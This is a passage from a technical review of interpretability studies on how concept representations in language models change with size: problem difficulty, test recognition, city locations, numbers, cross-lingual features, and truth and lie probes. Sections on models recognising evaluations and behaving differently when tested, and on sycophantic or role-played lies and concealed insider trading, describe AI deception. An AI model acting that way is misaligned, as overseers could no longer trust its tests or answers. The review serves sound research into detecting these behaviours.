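| Problems | Source of the ratings | Highest ρ | γ | Reduction in the gap with ten times the parameters |
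|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | People | 0.81 | 0.066 | 14% |
| AMC | People | 0.88 | 0.045 | 10% |
| GSM8K | Language models | 0.58 | 0.020 | 5% |

The probes improve slowly with size on all three sets. Lugoloobi and Russell describe a rise from 0.82 to 0.89 on the AMC problems. A hundredfold increase in parameters would raise a score of 0.82 only to about 0.85, according to their fitted curve. Size explains 40% of the variance in the logarithm of the gap for AMC and 12% for GSM8K, so other factors account for much of the difference between models.

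One of these is further training. Specialised training raised the Codeforces score by 0.03 to 0.04 in three 7B models based on Qwen2.5, and lowered it by 0.05 to 0.06 in three 32B models. These changes are almost as large as the whole AMC range, even though model size stayed the same. Lugoloobi and Russell trained a 1.5B model to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. During this training, the model's probe for human-rated difficulty also improved, while its probe for model-rated difficulty got worse.

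The choice of probe probably contributes less. Lugoloobi and Russell reported each model's best probe across all layers and several token positions, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from. But with 500 problems per set, the sampling error at these correlations is only about 0.01, so this selection could explain only a small part of the rise on AMC.

They take the difference between the datasets as evidence that models represent human difficulty more consistently than difficulty for other models. This may be true, but the AMC and GSM8K ratings also apply to different problems, and noise in the GSM8K ratings would limit any probe. Rating the same problems both ways could separate these explanations. The existing scores also come from a separate probe for each dataset, so they don't show that a general direction for difficulty becomes stronger with size. Training a probe on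 mathematics and testing it on programming would help test this.

### Whether a prompt is a test

If a model recognises a test and behaves differently during it, the result could be a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) looked for this recognition in 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The score for this recognition rose with model size, and the researchers describe the relationship as a power law that could help forecast the behaviour of larger models.

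The correlation with size was 0.60. If the 15 models count as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.85, so any real trend could be much weaker or stronger. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found the opposite trend across 11 models from three families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six of its models, which have 7 to 49 billion parameters. The distinction is therefore readable in many models, but it is less clear that it becomes more readable with size.

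Chaudhary et al. and Manek computed a direction from one set of prompts and tested it on another. They scored it by the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer, so an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7. This score is reasonable for testing whether the activations differ along the direction, but it is misleading as a measure of abstraction, because an AUROC of 0.3 means that the direction ranks the new prompts in reverse.

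Noël argues that the sign of the trend depends on the prompts researchers use to extract the direction. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six of presenting it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks. Noël then used each pair to extract a direction from each of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between score and model size was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Changing only the wording for ordinary use moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

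Four models are very few for a correlation, but chance in the choice of scoring prompts does not explain this range. When Noël split those prompts in half, each pair of wordings gave a similar trend on both halves. The Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families also had both positive and negative trends. Most trends were positive in every family, with a high of 83% in one, so the score may tend weakly to rise with size, but a single pair of wordings isn't enough to establish this.

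The directions also differed between pairs of wordings. Across ten models, two directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Using more tasks therefore makes a direction more precise but not more general. If larger models had a more abstract representation of being tested, the cosine between directions from different pairs should rise with model size. Measuring that would test the claim about abstraction more directly than the AUROC does.

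In the Qwen2.5 experiment, consistent differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Much more of the variance arose because different wordings ranked the models differently. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison needs about nine pairs of wordings, if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

The prompts used to score the directions are also a problem because they represent tests with multiple-choice questions and ordinary use with real user requests, which a classifier based on word counts can separate with an AUROC of 0.993. For four of Manek's models, Noël also computed directions after randomly swapping the labels in the extraction prompts. These meaningless directions still reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores.

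Chaudhary and colleagues' result holds up better. Picking the best of many layers raises the score even without a real signal. When Noël subtracted this advantage, the correlation with size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. But Noël did not rerun the 15 models with other wordings, so the trend could still depend on the original prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues had left the Qwen family out of their main analysis because its small models had unusually high scores. In Noël's experiment, the small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones for exactly half of the pairs.

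The objection also applies in principle to truth and refusal, because researchers often compute those directions from a single kind of contrast. It is weaker for truth, because Marks and Tegmark compared directions from several datasets and included negated statements, which reverse the most obvious superficial cue.

### Locations and numbers

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) applied the same tests to 17 models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For each of 45 cities, they recorded the activation at the end of the phrase "The city of [name]" and trained linear probes to predict the city's latitude and longitude from it. In every model, the probes explained between 43% and 68% of the variance in each coordinate on held-out cities. With shuffled coordinates, they explained almost none.

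This map of the world is not more accurate in larger models. Averaged over both coordinates, the explained share is 59% in the six models with at most 4 billion parameters and 57% in the five with at least 24 billion. The comparison may slightly favour small models, because each probe was trained on only 36 cities, and with so few examples extra width tends to lower held-out scores. Still, by this measure, the linear map in a model with 0.6 billion parameters is about as accurate as those in models a hundred times larger.

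Wu and colleagues also tested whether models represent numbers the same way when they are written as digits and as words. They used single neurons, which are individual entries in a layer's internal calculation, rather than concept directions. In every model, some neurons each responded most strongly to numbers near a particular value. Wu and colleagues measured each of these neurons' responses to the numbers from 1 to 40, written as digits ("17") and as words ("seventeen"), and correlated the two sets of responses. If a neuron represents the number itself, the correlation should be close to 1.

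| Family | Parameters, in billions | Average correlation between digits and words, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.65, 0.69 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.46, 0.38, 0.01, 0.36 |
| Phi | 3.8, 14 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Mistral | 8, 24 | 0.60, 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 | 9, 27 | 0.69, 0.51 |

In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, random neurons had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51, so the selected neurons keep their tuning only partly. The correlation rises slightly with size in Llama and Mistral and falls in the other three families. It falls most in Qwen3, although these neurons are rare among the best-tuned ones there. A direction that combines many neurons might transfer better than any single neuron. But if abstraction increased with size for every concept, we would not expect the correlation to fall in three of the five families.

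### Linear and nonlinear probes

Most of these studies used only linear probes, so they can't show whether larger models store a greater share of the available information linearly. Agarwal (2026), in *POOLBENCH*, compared linear probes with small neural networks for 17 concepts, ranging from academic tone to toxicity. The measure was

gap = AUROC of the neural network − AUROC of the linear probe,

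and Agarwal treated a concept as nonlinear if the gap was at least 0.03. Six of the 17 concepts crossed this threshold in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and five did in Mistral-7B.

Sentiment in film reviews was one of them, with a gap above the threshold in two models and just below it, at 0.027, in Mistral-7B. This seems to contradict Di Palma and colleagues, who found linear and nonlinear classifiers equally good. The difference may come from the texts. Agarwal used passages of 300 to 500 tokens and averaged the activations over each one, which can mix praise and criticism. Di Palma and colleagues used much shorter texts and, when comparing classifiers, only the last token. Whether a concept is linear can thus depend on how researchers turn a text into a single activation.

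The results for two other concepts are unclear. Agarwal lists legal formality and the density of negations among the nonlinear concepts, but also reports that the neural network did worse than the linear probe on both.

A small or negative gap does not always mean that a representation is linear. For causation, contrast and hedging, both probes scored close to chance, and the neural network scored lower than the linear probe because it overfitted its 1,400 training passages. Since neither probe detected these concepts, the gap is not evidence of how the models represent them.

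The gap also doesn't measure abstraction when both probes work well. It would be zero for both the plain and the negated statements about Paris and France, even though the probe trained on the plain statements failed on the negated ones. To measure abstraction, Agarwal would have to train a probe on one kind of passage and test it on another. *POOLBENCH* also can't show whether the gap changes with model size, because its three models all have between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

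Five of these concepts have decodability scores across model sizes. Only sentiment also has linearity scores, and only the size of a number has separate transfer scores. A dash in the table means that the results above provide no score.

| Concept | Decodability across sizes | Linearity across sizes | Transfer across sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Tested from 1B to 8B: about 90% accuracy at every size | Tested from 1B to 8B: linear and nonlinear classifiers about equally good at every size | Only an unscored hint for French |
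| Harmful requests and refusal | — | — | — (refusal direction shared across languages, but not compared by size) |
| Difficulty of a problem | Tested in 60 models: rises slowly for human ratings, barely for model ratings | — | — |
| Whether a prompt is a test | Tested from 0.27B to 70B: rises in one study and falls in another; the sign can depend on the prompts | — | Not separable from decodability, because the score counts reversed rankings as successes |
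| Location of a city | Tested from 0.6B to 72B: present in every model, with no clear rise | — | — |
| Size of a number | Tested from 0.6B to 72B: strong in every model | — | Tested for single neurons: rises slightly in two families and falls in three |
| The 17 concepts in *POOLBENCH* | — (all models have 7B to 9B) | — (gaps measured, but only at similar sizes) | — |

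## Concepts shared across languages

The words "small", "petit" and "小" look nothing alike, so a direction that represents smallness in English, French and Chinese cannot be tracking spelling. Sharing across languages is therefore one of the stricter tests of abstraction. It also matters for training probes, because labelled examples are plentiful in English and scarce in most other languages. A probe trained on English works on Estonian text only if the model uses roughly the same direction for both. Instruction-tuned models seem to use roughly the same direction for refusal across languages, but that finding isn't based on a comparison of models by size.

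### Features learned without labels

Much of this research does not start from a labelled concept. It first splits activations into many learned features and then checks which of them are active in several languages. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a long list. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, write this as

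x = b + Σ fᵢ(x)·vᵢ + ε(x),

where x is the activation, b is a constant, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Training favours solutions in which nearly all the fᵢ are zero for any given token. Many of the resulting features match something a person can name, such as plural nouns or the past tense. If the same feature is active on plural nouns in English and in Turkish, the model represents plurality along a common direction in the two languages.

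A transcoder imitates a step of the model's computation instead of describing a single activation. Each layer of a transformer contains a block called an MLP, which processes every token's activation separately. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output through a sparse set of features. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features found at one layer also help to predict the MLP outputs of later layers. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, define the features at layer ℓ and the predicted output at layer ℓ′ as

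z(ℓ) = ReLU(W_enc·h(ℓ) + b_enc)

m(ℓ′) = Σ W_dec(ℓ→ℓ′)·z(ℓ) + b_dec, summed over all layers ℓ up to ℓ′.

Here h is the MLP's input, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers can use these weights to estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the model's answer.

Both tools are approximations, and what they find depends on the text used to train them. If that text contains very little Finnish, either tool may never learn a feature specific to Finnish grammar. It would then have to describe Finnish sentences with features learned from English, and the two languages would appear to share more features than they do.

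### Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does.

To measure this, Anthropic's researchers took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which transcoder features were active anywhere in each version. If E is the set of features active in the English version and F the set active in the French one, then

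overlap = (number of features in both E and F) / (number in E or F or both).

If each version activates 100 features and the two share 40 of them, the overlap is 40/160, or 25%. The researchers computed this overlap separately for each layer and pair of languages, and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

The comparison with unrelated paragraphs is necessary because some features are active in almost any text. If every paragraph activated a random share p of all features, the active features of any two paragraphs would overlap by about p/(2 − p), which is 5% for p = 0.1 and 25% for p = 0.4. A model whose features are active more often would have a higher overlap even if none of its features represented meaning.

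Translations overlapped most in the middle layers, while features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language. Haiku showed more overlap than the smaller model, and the difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. Shared spelling is less likely to explain the overlap in these pairs, because Chinese has few spellings in common with English or French. English and French share many, so a feature that detects the word "table" would be active in both.

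However, this is only one comparison between two models, so it is limited evidence about scale. Anthropic has not published the size of either model, and the two may also differ in how much French and Chinese text they were trained on. Each model also needs its own transcoder. If one transcoder divides concepts more finely than the other, the measured overlap could differ even if both models share concepts across languages to the same degree.

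The researchers gave Haiku three prompts, in English, French and Chinese, that asked for the opposite of "small". Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 contributed enough to the answer to appear in the simplified diagram for every language. The researchers then suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt. Haiku responded with a synonym in the correct language each time. So these features carry over between languages and affect the answer. However, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength, which makes the result weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

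### Grammar in two models of equal size

Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether models share grammatical concepts across languages. They used sentences in 23 languages, annotated for properties such as number, gender and tense, and trained one linear probe for each property in each language. The probes used activations from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for those 23 languages.

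For every probe, they identified the 32 sparse-autoencoder features that most influenced its output, then measured how much these sets overlapped across languages, using the same formula as Anthropic. The overlap reached 50% for some properties, which for a pair of languages would mean sharing about 21 of the 32 features. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

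Two random sets of 32 features from a list of more than 20,000 would almost never overlap. Comparing different grammatical properties provides a better baseline, because some features might influence almost any grammatical probe. Brinkmann and colleagues found that pairs of different properties shared 13.9% of their multilingual features on average. Masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%, probably because languages often mark both in a single ending or pronoun.

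When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the probes' performance in Llama-3-8B fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a few widely shared features account for most of what the probes detect. These removals test the probes rather than the model. However, Brinkmann and colleagues also changed the features during translation, which altered the grammar of the model's output.

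Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B have the same number of parameters, so comparing them cannot show the effect of size, but it can help separate that effect from the effect of language coverage. Llama shared grammatical features across languages about as much as Aya did, although only Aya was trained for broad language coverage. The autoencoders were trained on mostly English text, which could have inflated the overlap in both models. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoders could also reconstruct activations for other languages, which limits this problem but does not rule it out.

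### Changing the mixture of languages

Harrasse and colleagues avoided this problem by training their transcoders on equal amounts of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text. They also trained their own language models, so they could vary the share of English from 90% to 20% and split the rest equally among the other four languages.

They scored each feature by how evenly it is active across languages. If p(l) is the share of a feature's active sequences that are in language l, the score is the entropy

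H = −Σ p(l)·log p(l),

divided by its maximum, log 5. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one that is active equally often in two languages scores 0.43, and one that is active equally often in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, which have about 178 million parameters, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. This pattern appeared with every share of English in the training data, and also in a model trained on no English, where scores were highest in layers 5 and 6. A shared middle stage therefore does not require a dominant language. Language-specific features in the last layers help determine the output language. Harrasse and colleagues could suppress one language and substitute another by changing a small set of these features.

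The entropy score is a less strict test than the comparison of translations, because a feature that is active at every comma would score close to 1 without representing a concept. Harrasse and colleagues also weighted features by how often they were active, which gives such general-purpose features more influence on the average. Their diagrams of individual computations are better evidence that the middle layers share meaning across languages, because features for related words form multilingual clusters in them.

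The rise and fall was missing in a smaller model with 4 layers and 68.5 million parameters, where every layer had a similar score. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs some minimum size to develop the pattern. This is plausible because a model needs some layers to translate words into shared concepts and others to translate them back. But the small model was trained on simple children's stories and the larger ones on web text, so the difference could come from the training data, the depth or the parameter count. Llama-3.2-1B did have the pattern, so if there is a minimum size, it is far below the size of the models in which researchers usually study concept directions.

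### Moving a concept from one language to another

Cross-lingual concept patching tests whether a model uses such shared representations to produce its output. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, illustrate it with the concepts "mill" and "skirt":

1. The model translates the word for "mill" from Spanish into English and from Polish into Russian. At the last token of the word to be translated, the experimenters record the activations from a chosen layer onwards and average them over the language pairs.
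2. The model then begins to translate the Estonian word for "skirt", "seelik", into French.
3. The experimenters replace the activations at "seelik" with the averaged ones for "mill".

If the model now writes "moulin", the French for "mill", the averaged activations carried the concept without determining the language. The activations came from four languages, none of them Estonian or French, so a representation tied to one of those four should not have produced the right French word.

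Körner and colleagues did this with 256 pairs of nouns at 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. They counted an answer as correct only if the model produced the whole expected word, because a correct first token can still lead to the wrong word, such as "organizer" instead of "organ". For most language pairs and throughout training, the patched model produced the intended word at least as often as when it was simply asked to translate that word. The shared concepts therefore form early in training.

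Körner and colleagues examined the outputs by hand and found that some of patching's gain over ordinary translation came from changes in behaviour rather than better translation. Patching can make a model translate a word that it would otherwise copy, or select a different sense of an ambiguous word. Without patching, for example, the model sometimes copied the French "coin" into English instead of writing "corner".

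How well a language fitted into the shared space depended on its share of the training text. English made up half of the text for most of training, Spanish and French about 6% each, and Estonian and Finnish about 1% each. So the amount of training matters even when model size is fixed, as it did for truth probes in Pythia-6.9B.

### Verb endings and language-specific neurons

Anthropic's comparison suggests that sharing increases with model size, but a comparison across more models gave less clear results. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how models match a verb to its subject, as in the Spanish "yo como" (I eat) and "tú comes" (you eat). They looked for the responsible attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

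They ran each model on a prompt with the wrong subject and replaced the output of one head with its output for the right subject. Let Δ be the logit of the correct ending minus the logit of the wrong one. The head's importance is then

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_wrong) / (Δ_right − Δ_wrong),

which is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the preference for the correct ending. Repeating this for every head produces a map of which heads matter in a language. Gidi and colleagues ignored the sign of each effect and correlated the maps of different languages within the same model.

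Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59. Gidi and colleagues also used a broader measure that covers languages such as Chinese and Swedish, whose verbs don't change with the subject. These languages had much less in common with the first group. English was more similar to the first group in the third person singular, where its verbs add an ending, as in "speaks". So how much two languages share depends on whether they require the same operation, as well as on the model.

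To test the effect of size, Gidi and colleagues compared five BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, three Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion, and two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion, along with two single models. Similarity rose with size in some families but levelled off or changed little in others. Better accuracy on the task did not reliably go with more sharing either. In BLOOM-1.7B, however, similarity tended to rise over the course of training, which again suggests that it depends on the amount of training rather than the number of parameters.

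This result and Anthropic's measure different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. Several heads can write to the same direction, so a larger model with more heads could use different ones for Spanish and Russian while representing person and number the same way in both. The correlation would then understate how much of the representation the languages share. Subject-verb agreement is also a narrow grammatical task, and a model might share the meanings of words across languages more readily than the rules for word endings.

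Wu and colleagues looked instead for neurons that serve one language. In each of their 17 models, they ranked neurons by how strongly they appeared to affect the loss on Chinese or English sentences, then set the highest-ranked ones to zero. Removing the Chinese neurons damaged predictions for Chinese significantly more than for English in all 17 models, while removing the English neurons damaged predictions for English significantly more than for Chinese in only five.

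The apparent asymmetry between Chinese and English, in which Chinese has its own machinery and English relies on machinery that all languages use, depends on how one defines an important neuron. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how active they were, rather than by their estimated effect on the loss, each language had a significant effect in seven of nine models. They describe the asymmetry as reversing, although by these counts it disappears.

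The same data show no consistent effect of size. If larger models shared more between languages, the harm from removing their Chinese neurons should be less confined to Chinese.

| Family | Parameters, in billions | Extra damage to Chinese, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 6.0, 8.2, 9.8, 8.8 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 3.3, 2.8, 3.2, 1.9, 1.0, 2.8 |
| Phi | 3.8, 14 | 9.1, 4.6 |
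| Mistral | 8, 24 | 6.8, 7.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 9, 27 | 4.6, 7.1 |

The extra damage rises from the smallest to the largest model in three families and falls in two. This is only weak evidence against growing abstraction, because a model can have shared concepts and still need neurons that turn them into Chinese words. Language-specific features in the last layers of Harrasse and colleagues' models do something similar.

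### Does a lack of room force languages to share?

Dufter and Schütze argued in 2020 that multilingual models share representations across languages because their capacity is limited. If so, larger models should share less. Suppose a model has to represent 10,000 concepts in five languages. Representing them separately in each language would take 50,000 features, while sharing them would take 10,000, plus some to keep track of the language. A model with room for 20,000 features would have to share, but one with room for 100,000 could keep the languages separate.

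Sharing features across languages helps even when a model has enough capacity to represent each language separately, because a shared feature is trained on examples from every language. Suppose a multilingual model needed about 1,000 co-occurrences to represent a relation linearly, as OLMo-7B did. A relation with 900 in English and 200 in French would pass that threshold only if both languages trained the same representation. Brinkmann and colleagues likewise suggest that a model that learns good abstractions from English can learn further languages more efficiently. More text in each language might reduce this benefit.

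The available comparisons do not support the prediction that larger models share less. Haiku shares more than the smaller model, and Gidi and colleagues report that similarity rises, levels off or barely changes with size, depending on the model family, with no general decline. Defenders of the capacity argument could reply that larger models also learn more concepts. If a model has ten times the capacity but represents ten times as much, space is as scarce as before. The comparisons are therefore stronger evidence against the prediction about released models than against the idea that scarce capacity leads to sharing.

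If languages share concepts only because the model runs out of capacity, sharing should become common late in training, when the model has much more to store. The gradual rise in sharing in BLOOM-1.7B fits this prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that shared features take time to learn. The early appearance of shared concepts in EuroLLM-1.7B is harder to explain by limited capacity.

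A proper test would vary only the model's width and keep the training text, the languages and the number of concepts fixed. If limited capacity forces languages to share representations, the overlap between translations, relative to unrelated text, should fall once the model is wide enough to represent every language separately. Harrasse and colleagues trained models of two sizes, but on different text, so comparing them cannot settle the question.

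### Languages that never met in training

Languages learned by separate models do not compete for the same limited capacity. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that were each trained on only one of nine languages. The models had different vocabularies and shared no parameters, and a check found at most 0.1% English in the training text for the non-English languages.

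Zhou and colleagues gave each pair of models the same sentences in translation and compared the activations with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The CKA score is high when sentences that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other, and rotating either set of activations does not change it. In the last layer, the average score was 0.78 for translations and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled one model's sentences. This comparison matters more than the raw score because width and depth can inflate CKA.

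The score for translations rose steadily as the training text for each language grew from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes. The models trained on 5 or 10 megabytes have 39 million parameters and the others have 125 million, so the rise between 10 and 100 megabytes could come from more data, a larger model or both. The score also rose in the other two steps, where only the amount of data changed.

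There is less evidence that size matters by itself. Zhou and colleagues also compared five single-language models from different research groups, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. These models' average score on the same set of sentences was 0.71, slightly below that of the 125-million-parameter models. The five models have different designs and cover different languages, which may have lowered the score, but there is no sign of a large gain from having about ten times as many parameters. Across the 36 pairs of smaller models, the distance between the two languages' syntax predicted the score better (rank correlation −0.64) than the models' average loss did (−0.43).

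A high CKA score implies that two spaces have a similar shape, but a concept may still have a different direction in each. Zhou and colleagues therefore mapped one model's activations X onto the other's activations Y using the rotation W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖², which preserves all lengths and angles. On sentences not used to fit W, the nearest neighbour of a rotated activation was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

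The rotation also transferred facts. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's activation for one country, rotated it, and inserted it where another model was reading the name of a different country. Across five target languages, this made the first country's capital more probable in 66% to 85% of cases. Activations from the target model itself did so in 76% to 98% of cases, and random ones in about half. Any increase in probability counted as a success, so the model may have changed its answer less often.

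Much of the similarity between languages can thus arise without pressure to save space, because texts in different languages describe the same world. But almost nothing matched without the rotation, so separate training doesn't provide the common directions that an English probe would need to work in French. Something else has to align the languages in a multilingual model. Limited capacity could still contribute to this alignment, as could texts that mix languages and shared tokens such as names and numbers.

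## Lying, sycophancy and deception

Lies are a harder test of abstraction than translation, where a direction shared by several languages has the same meaning to represent each time. In most of the studies below, a model lies if it is pushed to assert something it would otherwise deny. The false statement is then the model's own output, and the instruction, role or user's opinion that prompted it may change the activations as much as the falsehood does. A direction that marked both "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and a false answer given to please a user would be very abstract. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) starts instead from the expectation that simple kinds of deception rely on separate mechanisms.

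### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked for such a direction mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model of width 8,192. They used about 1,200 statements for each of four kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical and fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). For a fifth kind, ethical truth, they used 4,000 short descriptions of actions, which the assistant calls wrong or not wrong. Some false statements contain "not" and others have a changed number or name, so a probe cannot rely on negation alone.

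Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of truth, and the probes transferred well among all five kinds. They also transferred to some older tests of honesty, including cases where a model conceals insider trading.

However, the probes for the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice science question, recorded its answer, then asked again with a biography of an expert who favours one of the answers. Suppose the model first answers A. If the expert favours D and the model switches to D, the new answer counts as a lie. If the expert favours A and the model repeats A, it counts as honest. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement.

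A switch to the expert's answer may not be a lie. The 70B model switched in 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was confident. An unsure model may have good reason to change its answer when a professor of physics gives a different one, and a truth direction should not mark the new answer as false. Ying and colleagues kept only questions on which the first answer had a probability above 0.5, and got similar results when they instead kept only questions the model had first answered correctly. This filtering makes honest revision less likely but doesn't rule it out. A probe trained on the sycophancy data scored above 0.95 on that data, but it may have detected a conflict between the expert's answer and the model's first choice.

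In the other set of lies, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues counted the true ones as lies. A probe trained on these data scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths. The reversed labels explain much of this low score. If true statements were counted as true, the same probe would score about 0.72, so it had found a direction partly shared with ordinary truth. The probes for ordinary truth scored near chance on the role-play data, so they tracked neither what was true nor what the user expected.

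### Training on everything at once

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the data together, and it did about as well on each kind as the best probe trained on a single kind. They infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on narrower data fails to find it. Likewise, in the opening example about Paris and France, training on all four statements recovered a direction that training on two had missed. Ying and colleagues hypothesize that the model contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from general ones to ones that work for a single kind of truth.

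They also found five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false in every set. The accuracy of the first direction ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After removing these shared directions, they could still find others that were accurate on one kind and close to chance on the rest.

The joint probe is weaker evidence for a general direction than it seems, because its training data included every kind of lie and truth in its test data. Suppose seven kinds of truth have perpendicular directions and no direction in common. The sum of those directions has a cosine of 1/√7 = 0.38 with each one. If the classes are well separated, with ‖u‖/2σ = 4, the formula of Yang and colleagues gives a probe along that sum an error of about 7% on every kind. Ying and colleagues accept that their general directions may be sums of this sort. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding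 the general direction slightly worsened the model's choice between right and wrong answers, while adding most of the specific directions improved it.

Distinguishing a common direction from such a sum requires leaving a kind of truth out of training. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, using probes that predicted whether the model's own answer was correct on seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Probes trained on six sets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly, and no weighted sum of the six separate directions closed the gap. A probe trained on all seven sets did about as well as the plain sum of seven separate probes, as expected if the directions had little in common. Probes transferred mainly among the general-knowledge sets.

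However, a model that gets a sum wrong usually isn't lying, because it doesn't have a better answer. These probes may therefore measure the model's confidence, and doubt about a calculation could well look different from doubt about a date. Azizian and colleagues used three models with at most 8 billion parameters, too narrow a range to show an effect of size.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions for correct answers on three sets of questions in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. No two directions in the same model had a cosine above 0.31. The directions were least alike in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the largest models, where no cosine exceeded 0.10 in absolute value. The results show no sign that larger models in this range use more similar directions for correctness across tasks.

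Probes tested on a kind of lie left out of their training have done better in a larger model. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers produced by language models. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on all but one averaged 0.850 on the dataset left out. The second average rises to 0.915 without the hardest dataset, in which the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Varied training therefore helps a probe recognise a kind of lie that was missing from its data, which would not happen if the probe were only adding up unrelated directions. Al Zami and colleagues did not run the same test on a small model, so the result doesn't show whether size made the difference.

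### A cosine that predicts transfer

Azizian and colleagues found that probes with a higher cosine transferred better to each other's tasks, but the correlation was only 0.59. Ying and colleagues blame the cosine. In their data, most of the variation in the 8,192-dimensional activations lies along fewer than 100 directions (or fewer than 200, according to their appendix). A probe's weights along the other directions barely affect its scores, but the ordinary cosine gives them full weight. Ying and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine,

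cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. A direction counts only as much as the activations vary along it.

Suppose two probes have identical weights, of total length 1, along the high-variance directions, and unrelated weights, of total length 3, along the thousands of other directions. Their ordinary cosine is about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so they look almost perpendicular. But if the variance along the other directions is a thousandth of that along the high-variance ones, their Mahalanobis cosine is 1/(1 + 0.009) = 0.99, and they would rank the test statements almost identically.

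Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five distributions, the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%.

The formula's numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the whole expression is the correlation between those scores. This makes the close fit less surprising, because one probe was trained on the test domain and separates its classes almost perfectly. The other probe must then do well if its scores correlate strongly with the first probe's, and badly if they don't. The Mahalanobis cosine therefore describes transfer very accurately, but it doesn't explain why two directions align. It also requires labelled data from the new domain, where one could measure the AUROC directly.

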